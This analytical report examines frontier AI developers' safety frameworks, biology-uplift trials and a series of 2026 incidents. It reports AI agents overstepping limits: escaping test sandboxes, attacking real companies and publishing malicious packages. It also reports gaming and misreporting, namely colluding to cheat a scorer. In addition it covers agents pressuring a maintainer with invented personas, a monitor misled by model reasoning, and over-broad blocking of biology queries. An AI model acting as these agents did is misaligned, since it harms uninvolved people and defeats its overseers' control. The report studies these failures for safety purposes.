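A developer can't prove that a model would let a novice build a weapon, because nobody will run the full experiment, and proving that it wouldn't is nearly as hard. Under the "cannot rule out" rule, the developer applies the safeguards for a threshold before anyone has shown that the model crosses it.

Anthropic adopted a version of this rule in October 2024, when it stopped relying on tests specified in advance. Staff instead had to make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. In May 2025 they could no longer make that case for Claude Opus 4. In one trial, people who used the model to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as people with only the internet. Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 crossed the threshold for helping people with basic training, but it applied its ASL-3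 safeguards when it released the model. These include filters that block dangerous requests and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

OpenAI did much the same that July with ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks on a computer. It treated the agent as High capability in biology without definitive evidence that the agent had reached that threshold, and treated GPT-5 the same way a few weeks later.

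The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to release a model with fewer safeguards. That is normally the developer, which also designs the tests, interprets the results and stands to profit from the release. How strict the rule is therefore depends on what the company finds convincing. This is a good reason to have outside reviewers, particularly for close decisions like the one on Mythos 5.

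Wrongly clearing a dangerous model could do far more harm than wrongly restricting a harmless one. The first error could lead to an attack that kills a great many people, most of them unconnected to the company, while the second hurts the company's users and reduces its sales. Suppose the first would do 1,000 times as much harm as the second, and that the safeguards work perfectly. Restricting the model is then the better choice whenever the chance that it is dangerous exceeds about 0.1%, or about 0.2% if the safeguards prevent only half the harm. A company that accepts numbers anywhere near these has reason to restrict a model without proof that it is dangerous.

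Caution still has drawbacks. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of affected questions "sometimes comically" broad. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model answered instead, so users usually got a weaker answer. Developers using the API could get no answer at all unless they set up a replacement. Anthropic admitted at launch that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and promised to reduce false alarms. Some of the people affected were presumably working on vaccines or diagnostics, so excessive caution could also weaken society's defences against an attack.

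Another drawback of the rule is that tests stop affecting the decision once a company can no longer rule a danger out. This has more or less happened with CB-1. Mythos 5 would have had the same safeguards whether it scored 0.77 or 0.91 on the planning tasks. Anthropic says it may analyse a threshold in less detail when the necessary safeguards are already in place. This is a sensible way to save effort, but its staff then learn less about how much the danger has grown, which they would need to know if a safeguard failed.

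Anthropic had similar trouble assessing the risk from strong attackers in February 2026. Zhang reports that the company could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic warned that it might soon be unable to rule out the next threshold with its existing methods. Zhang also quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, who told Canadian parliamentarians that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

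Within three months of that warning, Anthropic had rewritten its policy and revised the threshold for new weapons. It may have done so because the old threshold was badly worded and covered models whose help made little difference, or because it preferred to change a threshold it could no longer clear. Both could be true, and Anthropic's public documents don't show which mattered more.

Mythos 5 would have had difficulty passing under the October 2024 rule, which required a model to be "sufficiently far" from the threshold, because Anthropic described it as near the border of CB-2. But users of the public version met much the same safeguards either way, because Anthropic restricted Fable 5's help with advanced biology even though it had decided that the model fell short of the threshold.

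The choice of attacker matters more for theft. Filters on a public chatbot can stop a novice, who has no other way to access the model. Anthropic thought a sophisticated, well-resourced state that made a determined attempt would have a significant chance of obtaining Mythos 5's unrestricted biological abilities, for instance by stealing the weights. It didn't believe such states were currently prioritising this. If it was wrong about that, the filters would do little against the attacker that most concerned it.

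### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best public evidence about novices comes from a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent eight weeks working alone on laboratory tasks. The tasks imitated the main stages of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a virus that doesn't cause disease. Participants were randomly assigned to a group that could use language models as well as the internet (77 people) or a group that could use only the internet (76).

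Participants received a goal for each task and no instructions. They had to find suitable methods and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the researchers had arranged to have the usual safety filters turned off. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before learning which group they were in. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

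Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three central tasks, the trial's main outcome. Nine successes were too few to estimate the size of any effect precisely. The results were compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or raising it to 2.6 times the rate without AI.

Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to succeed. They planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would finish without AI and 40.4% with it, while a separate panel of experts and forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

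The researchers then combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model they hadn't planned to use. It estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there is about an 85% chance that AI helps at all. The model's estimate for completing the central sequence of three tasks was only 1.3, far below the nearly threefold improvement that would come from multiplying the single-task figure across all three. One possible reason is that the same capable people tended to succeed at everything, with or without AI.

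This trial can be read as cause for concern. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, so AI may have helped people get further even when they didn't finish. Participants worked four hours a day, weren't allowed to study at home and had to stop after eight weeks, and a determined attacker would have none of these limits. The models tested are now more than a year old. Five people with almost no training also completed the sequence using only the internet, which suggests the work may be easier than one would hope.

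A sceptic can point out that AI made no detectable difference to the outcome the researchers had chosen in advance. Participants also had advantages that an attacker would lack, including a fully equipped laboratory, a stock of materials, and models without safety filters. The researchers simplified some of the work and didn't ask anyone to join the stages into a single project. People who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to analyse in this way. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

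Both readings are fair if neither is overstated. The trial is reasonable evidence against the idea that mid-2025 models turned novices into competent virologists. It can't rule out a doubling of their chances, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case. It also has no bearing on CB-2, because no participant resembled a skilled attacker. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, was one of the funders, and the researchers consulted it about the design. The developers had an interest in the result, but the researchers registered the main outcome in advance and didn't tell the assessors which group each participant was in, which left little room for that interest to affect the result.

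### Why other trials give different answers

Novices seem to gain much more from AI when they work only on a computer. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. This is a large effect, an increase of about three and a half times. The study's figure of "4.16 times more accurate" is a ratio of odds.

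One result in the same study suggests that AI doesn't help with all knowledge tasks. On a test that required long answers about virology, novices with AI scored 0.534 and those without it 0.582, a difference that could be due to chance. AI may therefore help most with short, well-defined questions. If so, the length of the laboratory project, and not just the physical work, could explain part of the disappointing result there.

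Earlier studies found that language models helped little even with written tasks. Chan and colleagues describe an OpenAI study of 100 people in which GPT-4 improved accuracy at most mildly, and not by a statistically significant amount. An exercise by the research organisation RAND found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without a language model. Both studies used much weaker models than today's, so they are poor evidence about current risk.

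Zhang draws on 2026 work by Paskov, Wei and colleagues, which found that the results of human uplift studies depend on who takes part, how long they have and which tasks they do. Decision-makers often use these results without clearly understanding when a study's assumptions stop applying. For example, Anthropic's chemists and the novices in the laboratory trial differed in training, time, task and model, so nobody can say which difference explains the gap between their results.

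Chan and colleagues propose that future trials separately measure finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovering from failure. The step-by-step record in the laboratory trial is a start, because it shows progress that a pass-or-fail result would hide. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models, even though developers make decisions about such models every few months.

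### Can AI replace practical skill?

Whether developers should worry about novices depends partly on a dispute about tacit knowledge that predates chatbots. Tacit knowledge is skill that people find hard to put into words, such as telling by eye whether cells are healthy. Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who study weapons programmes, argue that threat assessments overrate information and underrate skill and organisation.

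In *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), Vogel contrasts two frames for thinking about biological weapons. In the "biotech revolution" frame, technology keeps getting cheaper and easier to use, so more people can make a weapon. Published methods and falling prices are then the natural evidence of a threat, and restricting information and materials is the natural remedy. In the "biosocial" frame, technology works only for people with the right experience, in a setting where they can learn from each other. An analyst using this frame will want to know who is in the laboratory and whether they have ever made the method work.

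One of Vogel's cases is the synthesis of poliovirus from its published genetic sequence, which American scientists announced in 2002. Many commentators took it as proof that terrorists could soon do the same, and so saw the published paper as the danger. Vogel found that the work had depended on the laboratory's long experience, including a technique that was difficult to learn from a written description, so the paper left out much of what a copycat would need.

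Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) examines groups with far more resources than any novice. The Soviet Union took years to move production of an anthrax weapon to a new plant, although the plant had written instructions and experienced staff. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult with the costly sarin programme, had trained scientists, but its biological attacks failed. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes such problems largely to bad management, and to secrecy that prevented colleagues from sharing what they had learned. Her argument is a reason to be careful not to overestimate the danger from skilled groups as well.

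Critics of this view can answer that it rests on a few old, secretive programmes, most of which had several problems at once. Commercial kits and services have also replaced some work that once took years to learn. And if a model can do the work of several specialists, a small group may depend less on the organisation that Aum Shinrikyo lacked.

A more direct answer is that AI can now put much of this practical knowledge into words. Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argued in a 2025 RAND paper that people overstate the tacit-knowledge barrier. As Chan and colleagues summarise the argument, current models can accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Vogel had used nearly the same case to argue the opposite. Chan and colleagues also cite a laboratory troubleshooting test on which the best model scored 43.8%, while virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their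 own fields.

These results show that models can give good practical advice, at least when an expert asks the question. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice when an answer is wrong. Participants in the laboratory trial seem to have had this difficulty. Those with AI became less convinced over the eight weeks that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

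The same trial doesn't fully support either side's account. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. But 55% of the internet group and 69% of the AI group succeeded, and the AI group did so about six days sooner on average. Assembling DNA was much harder, partly because participants had to choose the right components, and the models often recommended the wrong ones. Here participants lacked information that someone could have written down. Theorists of tacit knowledge would have expected growing cells to be the harder task.

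Automation may eventually reduce the need for laboratory skill. Chan and colleagues describe an AI-controlled robot that grew cells about as well as people do, and a laboratory robot that assembled DNA using scripts written by a language model. A novice is unlikely to own such equipment, but a state programme could buy it, so automation would probably help strong attackers first.

Vogel's and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's work suggests that a serious test of the danger from skilled groups would follow a team in a laboratory for months, through its mistakes and disagreements. Nobody appears to have published such a randomised trial. Anthropic has instead based its CB-2 decisions on computer tasks, written plans and the opinions of a few experts. In its experience, models tend to do worse in real work than in well-specified tests.

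## Harm from developers' own AI agents: the incidents of 2026

Developers' tests of biological misuse assume that a person wants to do harm and that a model might help. Until the summer of 2026, developers tested hacking skills on much the same assumption. Then, within two weeks of each other, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that AI agents under test had attacked real organisations or people. The agents were working on exercises meant to show how much a model could help a human hacker, and nobody had told them to attack real targets.

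### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking a test called ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that should have had no internet access. To measure everything the models could do, OpenAI left off many of the safeguards it uses in its products. An unreleased research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, drove most of the attack, and agents running on Sol itself played a smaller part.

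The sandboxes could still reach an internal service that supplied software packages. Agents found flaws in this service and used it to leave each other messages and to reach the internet, where they looked for solutions to their tasks. They found login credentials for Hugging Face users on public pages, and between 11 and 13 July they got into Hugging Face's production systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, they downloaded four private code repositories and saw a limited amount of internal data.

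Impossible tasks seem to have caused much of the trouble. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages came from this group. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that an OpenAI model had solved.

Three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour and published Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) puts the number of agents involved at about 1,200. Within four hours, the agents had found a cheat that worked on every ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to make the automatic scorer accept it. According to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, the investigators thought the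 agents attacked a company mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Most agents already had the right answer but believed the scorer would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores. Some agents read the messages, recognised the activity as wrong and refused to join in.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported:

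- In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, staff investigated an alert and traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the package service to exchange messages and move through the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, after the agents' heavy use had crashed the service, security staff took it offline and blocked the known flaws. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

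OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced a break-in by an unknown attacker. OpenAI linked the activity to the break-in on 20 July and disclosed its role the next day.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, while SC Media UK says their report went back to 26 June. Neither period includes late May, so what the public knows about the earliest missed warning comes from OpenAI.

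### Anthropic's three incidents, and a fourth

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports three incidents across six runs. An outside company had built the exercises. The prompts told Anthropic's model, Claude, that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude could therefore reach the internet without breaking out of anything, unlike OpenAI's agents.

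Each incident involved a different version of Claude. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and carried on after recognising that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

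Anthropic said in July that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because Claude had mostly made an honest mistake about where it was. It withdrew this explanation in September, after researchers replayed parts of Mythos 5's run with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic then identified two faults in its models: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify what it is already doing, and recklessness in pursuit of a task. It also regretted basing such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on what Claude said it believed.

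In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that the July search had missed. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts then found nothing else as serious. An ordinary check can miss events this rare. Before July, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts. A reviewer who read 1,000 of the 141,006 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six.

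### AISI's 122 runs

AISI's agents also did not need to break out, because the testers had deliberately given them internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute wanted to reproduce "what a capable human attacker could do", so it also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It ran an exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations.

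In the most serious case, an agent tried to covertly add malicious code to a public software project. It used several invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and shut the tests down within about an hour. It found no resulting harm but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

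Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs (21%), compared with one of 35 (3%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference between the models looks real, but the runs weren't independent, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. Some prompts also contained errors that made the agents think there was no legitimate solution. Agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had everything they needed, though, so these errors can't fully explain the misbehaviour.

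### Had the developers named this danger?

All these incidents are cases of loss of control, because the agents acted against the intentions of the people testing them.

| Incident | How agents reached real systems | What the organisation had recognised beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Broke out of sandboxes | The general danger, in its published frameworks |
| Anthropic | Used a connection left open by mistake | Milder forms of the same behaviour, in system cards |
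| AISI | Used internet access that testers had allowed | A risk it had judged acceptable with earlier models |

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published less than two months before the Hugging Face attack, defined loss of control to include "evading the controls of a model developer or user". That describes the attack almost exactly. The 2025 Preparedness Framework also considered dangers from the company's own models. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's review of that version, welcomed that it "prominently includes risks from misalignment during internal deployment", but found the planned safeguards inadequate. Neither passage describes anything as specific as agents in a test working together to attack another company.

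However, OpenAI hadn't given the danger much weight. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI classed bypassing safety mechanisms as only a Research Category, so a model's ability to do it would not by itself have crossed a threshold.

Anthropic had less in writing about loss of control. METR's December 2025 comparison of frameworks didn't list it among Anthropic's domains, though the company has since rewritten its policy. Anthropic's system cards had reported milder examples of biased reasoning and recklessness, but the company says its pre-release tests "did not anticipate" the incidents. It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

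OpenAI's definition of loss of control covers the inability to "reliably direct" a model as well as escapes, so it is wide enough to include both Anthropic's incidents and AISI's. A definition limited to escapes would have missed them, because those agents evaded no barrier. None of the incidents came close to OpenAI's definition of severe harm. A framework written for catastrophes can include loss of control and still give staff little guidance on a break-in that injures nobody.

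### Did the split between misuse and loss of control hide the risk?

To measure misuse realistically, testers remove a model's safeguards and give it the tools a criminal would have. If the agent might become the attacker, these steps also equip it to do harm. The hardest step for the agent at OpenAI was leaving the sandbox, and AISI's tests had no such step. A threat model that fit the July incidents would have listed the agent as the actor, passing the test as its motive, and the developer's computing power as its resources. Anthropic came close to conceding this when it wrote that an exercise with only fictional targets had seemed low-risk, but "we need to change how we model such threats".

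The same frame may help to explain the decision on 27 June to let the test continue. Hacking looks like progress in a hacking test, so staff who traced an alert to ExploitGym had a ready explanation for what they saw. This is a guess, because OpenAI hasn't explained the decision.

The companies' choices about where to use monitoring provide firmer evidence. OpenAI had automated monitors reading the written reasoning of many models in training and of most coding agents its staff used, but it didn't run them on the tests that led to the attack. Anthropic had spent months strengthening its security, and concluded in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that "what this work missed was evaluations". Both companies had protections against misbehaving agents but hadn't fully applied them to tests of what a model could do for a hacker.

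The opposing view is that the developers understood the danger and failed to contain it. OpenAI used sandboxes because it had considered what agents might do with internet access. Its technical report lists "unauthorized or uncontrolled outbound network activity" among the risks the controls addressed. The controls failed because agents found previously unknown flaws in the package service. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). It also estimates that the monitors it was using by late August would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. If so, OpenAI needed to switch on more of its existing safeguards rather than improve its threat model.

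These estimates are probably a little generous, because OpenAI improved its monitors after learning what they had to catch. Anthropic's results are less reassuring. One of its monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, the figure rose to about 50%.

Hindsight makes the missed warnings hard to judge. A note that one agent left for others in May looks ominous now, but it was one odd event in a company that runs a huge number of agents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 cases of agents acting against users' intentions, breaking out of tests or faking results. These cases show that the behaviour was familiar, but they didn't usually end in a break-in at another company.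 To decide whether OpenAI should have reacted sooner, an investigator would want to know how many similar alerts had led to nothing serious, which OpenAI doesn't appear to have disclosed.

The excuse of hindsight is weaker for 27 June, because the agents were already moving through the company's network and staff didn't have to predict anything. On 5 July, the leaders of the response apparently didn't understand that agents were communicating with each other, although an internal team had seen this in May. As in the hidden-profile experiments, nobody had put the facts together. Better communication might have helped even if everyone had kept the old threat model.

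On balance, OpenAI's written definitions correctly included harm by its own agents, but its tests were designed with a different actor in mind. The split between misuse and loss of control probably influenced where staff expected to find the danger, though it didn't stop anyone from thinking of it, and so left the misuse tests with too little protection against the agents taking them.

### Treating Astra as Critical

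On 7 August, while still investigating the attack, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in GPT-6 Astra, which it described as a separate development. Its framework requires safeguards for Critical models even before release, so OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

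Part of the Critical threshold concerns a model that can carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a broad goal. The July incident sounds much like this. OpenAI said it showed that agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments", and the agents did so through previously unknown flaws. Yet the main model behind the attack was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI considers Astra much more capable than Sol. OpenAI apparently hadn't treated the earlier models as Critical.

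One possible reason is that the threshold describes what "the model" can do, while in July about 1,200 agents shared their discoveries for days. A single agent might have failed where the group succeeded. If so, tests on single agents will underestimate what a developer's models can do when many copies run at once, whether the developer or a well-funded criminal gang is running them. The agents were also somewhat lucky to find working credentials in public.

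If OpenAI did regard the July models as below Critical, its framework did not require safeguards during their development. The company has since lowered the threshold for such safeguards in practice. It now requires monitoring of reasoning and actions whenever a model of Sol's ability or above uses tools in a test or in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. For Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools.

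Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test. When it released Astra in September, it restricted access to the most powerful cyber capabilities and acknowledged that this would also hinder some people who defend computer systems. Restricting access guards against misuse by outside users, so it would have made no difference in July, when no outside user was involved. OpenAI had also trained Astra to respect restrictions more reliably and added monitoring that can stop unauthorised activity, which would help against both misuse and harm from OpenAI's own agents.

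### New threat model or more of the same controls?

Most of the measures OpenAI announced on 18 August applied familiar controls to more of its work, including stronger sandboxes, tighter limits on network access and wider monitoring. These measures did not revise the company's threat model, which is its set of assumptions about who might cause harm, why or by what steps. To make time for the changes, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

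OpenAI is training agents to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents, and to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible. It is also writing clearer rules about when to escalate a concern and who can halt a test. These rules bear directly on the decision of 27 June.

The most important new assumption may be that a model can become dangerous well before release. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI concluded the attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security, and that the behaviour had formed in May. Training had rewarded some of it. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing it, but it found a flaw that let it copy the original and received a high reward.

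A safety review before release comes too late to prevent this. A stricter rule would require developers to make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptably low, before they begin a large training run. OpenAI did something similar when it held back its largest run and used smaller ones to gather evidence about its models' behaviour. Such evidence is limited because a smaller run may not produce the ability that makes the larger one dangerous.

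Anthropic stopped its hacking tests the day it found signs of a problem. Before restarting them, it added a system that blocks an agent's attempt to leave a sandbox, ends the task and alerts a person. It asked outside testers to cut off internet access by default, to confirm that every task has a solution, and to phrase limits in prompts as instructions. An instruction such as "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone leaves the connection open by mistake.

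Anthropic also added tests based on the incidents, which changed its threat model. In a simulated exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs, but only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. It's therefore hard to know how they would behave if the targets were real.

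Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic trained two versions, one of which practised on exercises that reward a model for accepting that it can't finish a task. Employees found the other version much more usable, and Anthropic released that one. The two versions' scores on alignment tests had differed only slightly, so the tests gave Anthropic little reason to choose the less usable one. Anthropic now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

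Some of Anthropic's changes began before July, so they can't be reactions to what happened then. In April it froze its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. These efforts suggest staff were already worried about badly designed training and about agents inside the company, even though they overlooked the tests.

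Both companies turned to METR, although the theory of threat rigidity would predict that companies under this much pressure consult fewer outsiders. Anthropic's agreement is the more generous. It runs for an initial eight weeks, gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information.

Developers' published frameworks have changed more slowly than their safety work. OpenAI had apparently not published its promised revision of the Preparedness Framework by mid-November, and the other large developers had last updated their frameworks in July or earlier. Outsiders can therefore see many new controls, but no new threshold for what a developer's own agents might do during a test.

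### Safe tests and realistic tests

People worried about criminals misusing an agent want to test it with open internet access and no filters, because criminals may have both. People worried about harm from the agent itself want its internet access limited and the filters left on. AISI now sensibly expects testers to justify internet access each time, but a test without it may understate what a hacker could do with the model.

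A simulated internet would be a reasonable compromise for measuring ability. It works less well for testing how an agent behaves when its actions have real consequences, because a model that recognises the simulation may do things it wouldn't do otherwise. Developers may therefore need to test ability in a sealed sandbox and run a separate test, with the agent's normal safeguards in place, of what it does when a task turns out to be impossible.

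## Team structure, commercial pressure and internal disagreement

In May, one OpenAI team noticed something about the company's agents that apparently hadn't reached the people who needed it in July. A company can also neglect a risk because none of its staff thought of it, or because it has a commercial interest in ranking the risk low. All three causes can look the same from outside, because each can leave a gap in a framework or test plan.

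### How to tell the explanations apart

| Explanation | What an investigator would expect to find | What would have closed the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody thought of the risk | No trace of it in emails, draft threat models or proposed tests | A new idea, perhaps from someone with different training |
| Staff thought of it and weren't heard | A memo, alert or objection that stopped before it reached a decision-maker | A way to get the warning to someone who could act |
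| The company had an interest in ranking it low | Decision-makers who knew about the risk and about the cost of dealing with it | A change in the cost, such as a law that also binds competitors |

Decision-makers who knew about a risk may still have honestly judged it to be small. To test whether commercial interest influenced their judgement, an investigator could compare how they ranked several risks supported by similar evidence. If they consistently ranked risks with expensive safeguards below those with cheap ones, commercial interest is the more likely explanation.

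Developers probably didn't leave concentration of power out of their frameworks through ignorance, since researchers have raised it in interviews. Neither ignorance nor an unheard warning explains why OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, because the company had tested for persuasion and explained its decision publicly. That leaves commercial interest or an honest judgement that monitoring would work better, and there isn't enough public evidence to tell which is right.

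A developer's financial interest can lead it to neglect a risk even when everyone understands the danger. Suppose a two-month delay would cost a developer $100 million in sales and remove a 1% chance of an accident that does $50 billion of damage. If the developer would have to pay only $2 billion of that, the delay would save it $20 million on average, which is less than the lost sales. But the delay would save society as a whole $500 million on average. Making the developer pay for all the damage would change its calculation, but a better threat model or a more outspoken tester would not.

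One of these explanations can also lead to another. If managers repeatedly reject a proposal to address a risk because it would delay products, staff may stop raising it, and people who join later may never hear of the risk. An investigator who arrived then would find a team that hadn't thought of it.

### Competing descriptions of a problem

Staff can also raise a risk, get a hearing and still lose the argument over what kind of problem it is. Sarah Kaplan (2008), in *Framing Contests*, studied such arguments by observing daily strategy-making at a company she calls "CommCorp". According to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school magazine, the company's research laboratory wanted to invest heavily in fibre optics, while others believed that the market had dried up.

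The evidence was ambiguous, and each group had its own frame, including a view of where the market was going and what sort of solution would be appropriate. Where the frames conflicted, people tried to make their own dominant. Kaplan told the Rotman School of Management that such a contest ends when somebody adjusts their frame to either neutralise opponents or win them over. A frame therefore limits what people see, but they can also use it deliberately to get support.

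Teams at an AI developer could easily disagree over how to classify the risk of persuasion by AI models. Staff who see it as a dangerous capability would look for evidence in experiments before release, and may want to hold back the model. If they see it as abuse of a product, they would look for suspicious accounts and close them. The choice also affects which team gets the work, the budget and a say in the release, so someone who runs the monitoring team may have an interest in arguing for monitoring even if they sincerely believe in it.

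Kaplan's account helps explain how a company can discuss a risk at length yet do little about it. But it comes from a single company in another industry, and nobody appears to have published a similar study of an AI developer. A frame may also win because it is right, so to show that it won through politics, a researcher would need to know what evidence each side had and whether the winning side answered the objections.

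### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness, its team for catastrophic risks, at the end of July. According to the report, senior staff in existing teams had taken over areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

OpenAI denied that it had disbanded the team. A spokesperson told TNW that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). All reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) carried the same statement.

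OpenAI has divided its safety work by risk domain. The disagreement is partly about whether three leaders under one head of safety still count as a team. That question would matter more if the leaders also reported to managers in the product groups, because those managers might control the leaders' pay, staff and deadlines. OpenAI hadn't named the three leaders when TNW updated its article.

The change came during a larger reorganisation. In July, OpenAI had moved its safety work back into its research organisation, and Johannes Heidecke, then head of safety, had left. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness since February, moved to work on the implications of AI systems that improve themselves. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) connected the change to wider restructuring. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public,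 and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff to cut back on "side quests".

These circumstances make a commercial motive plausible but don't establish one. TNW reported that nobody appeared to have lost a job, so the change probably saved little money directly. The simplest prediction of threat rigidity is that a company centralises control after a shock. OpenAI instead divided a central team within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face, though it may have planned the change before the attack.

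OpenAI had broken up other teams before. Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* lists Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment. These teams did different work, so their closures can't simply be counted as lost safety teams. Mission Alignment, for example, promoted the company's stated mission, and OpenAI moved its seven employees to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Still, earlier research reviewed in *Organization Matters* found that frequent reorganisation disrupts working relationships and institutional memory, which a company needs to connect strange events that happen months apart.

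OpenAI continued to restrict and delay its own work for the sake of safety after the change. In August it restricted internal work on GPT-6 Astra and, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, announced a pause in training. It later held back GPT-6.1 Astra. TNW had suggested judging the new structure by whether OpenAI announced its next pause or somebody else discovered it, and the August announcement counts in the company's favour. That test is limited, because a company can be open about the dangers it has found and still miss one that none of its domain leaders is responsible for.

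### One central team or several owners

The attack on Hugging Face, a loss of control during a hacking test, is a good argument for a central team. A cybersecurity leader might see it mainly as a hacking result, and a leader for self-improvement would have little reason to look at the test. Somebody responsible for every domain is more likely to notice a danger that no single domain clearly covers.

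A central team can also compare risks across domains. If the company can afford only one more month of expert testing, the biology and cybersecurity leaders each have reason to ask for it, and someone else has to choose between them. A team outside the product groups may also find it easier to recommend a delay. TNW points out that people can hold a named team to account afterwards.

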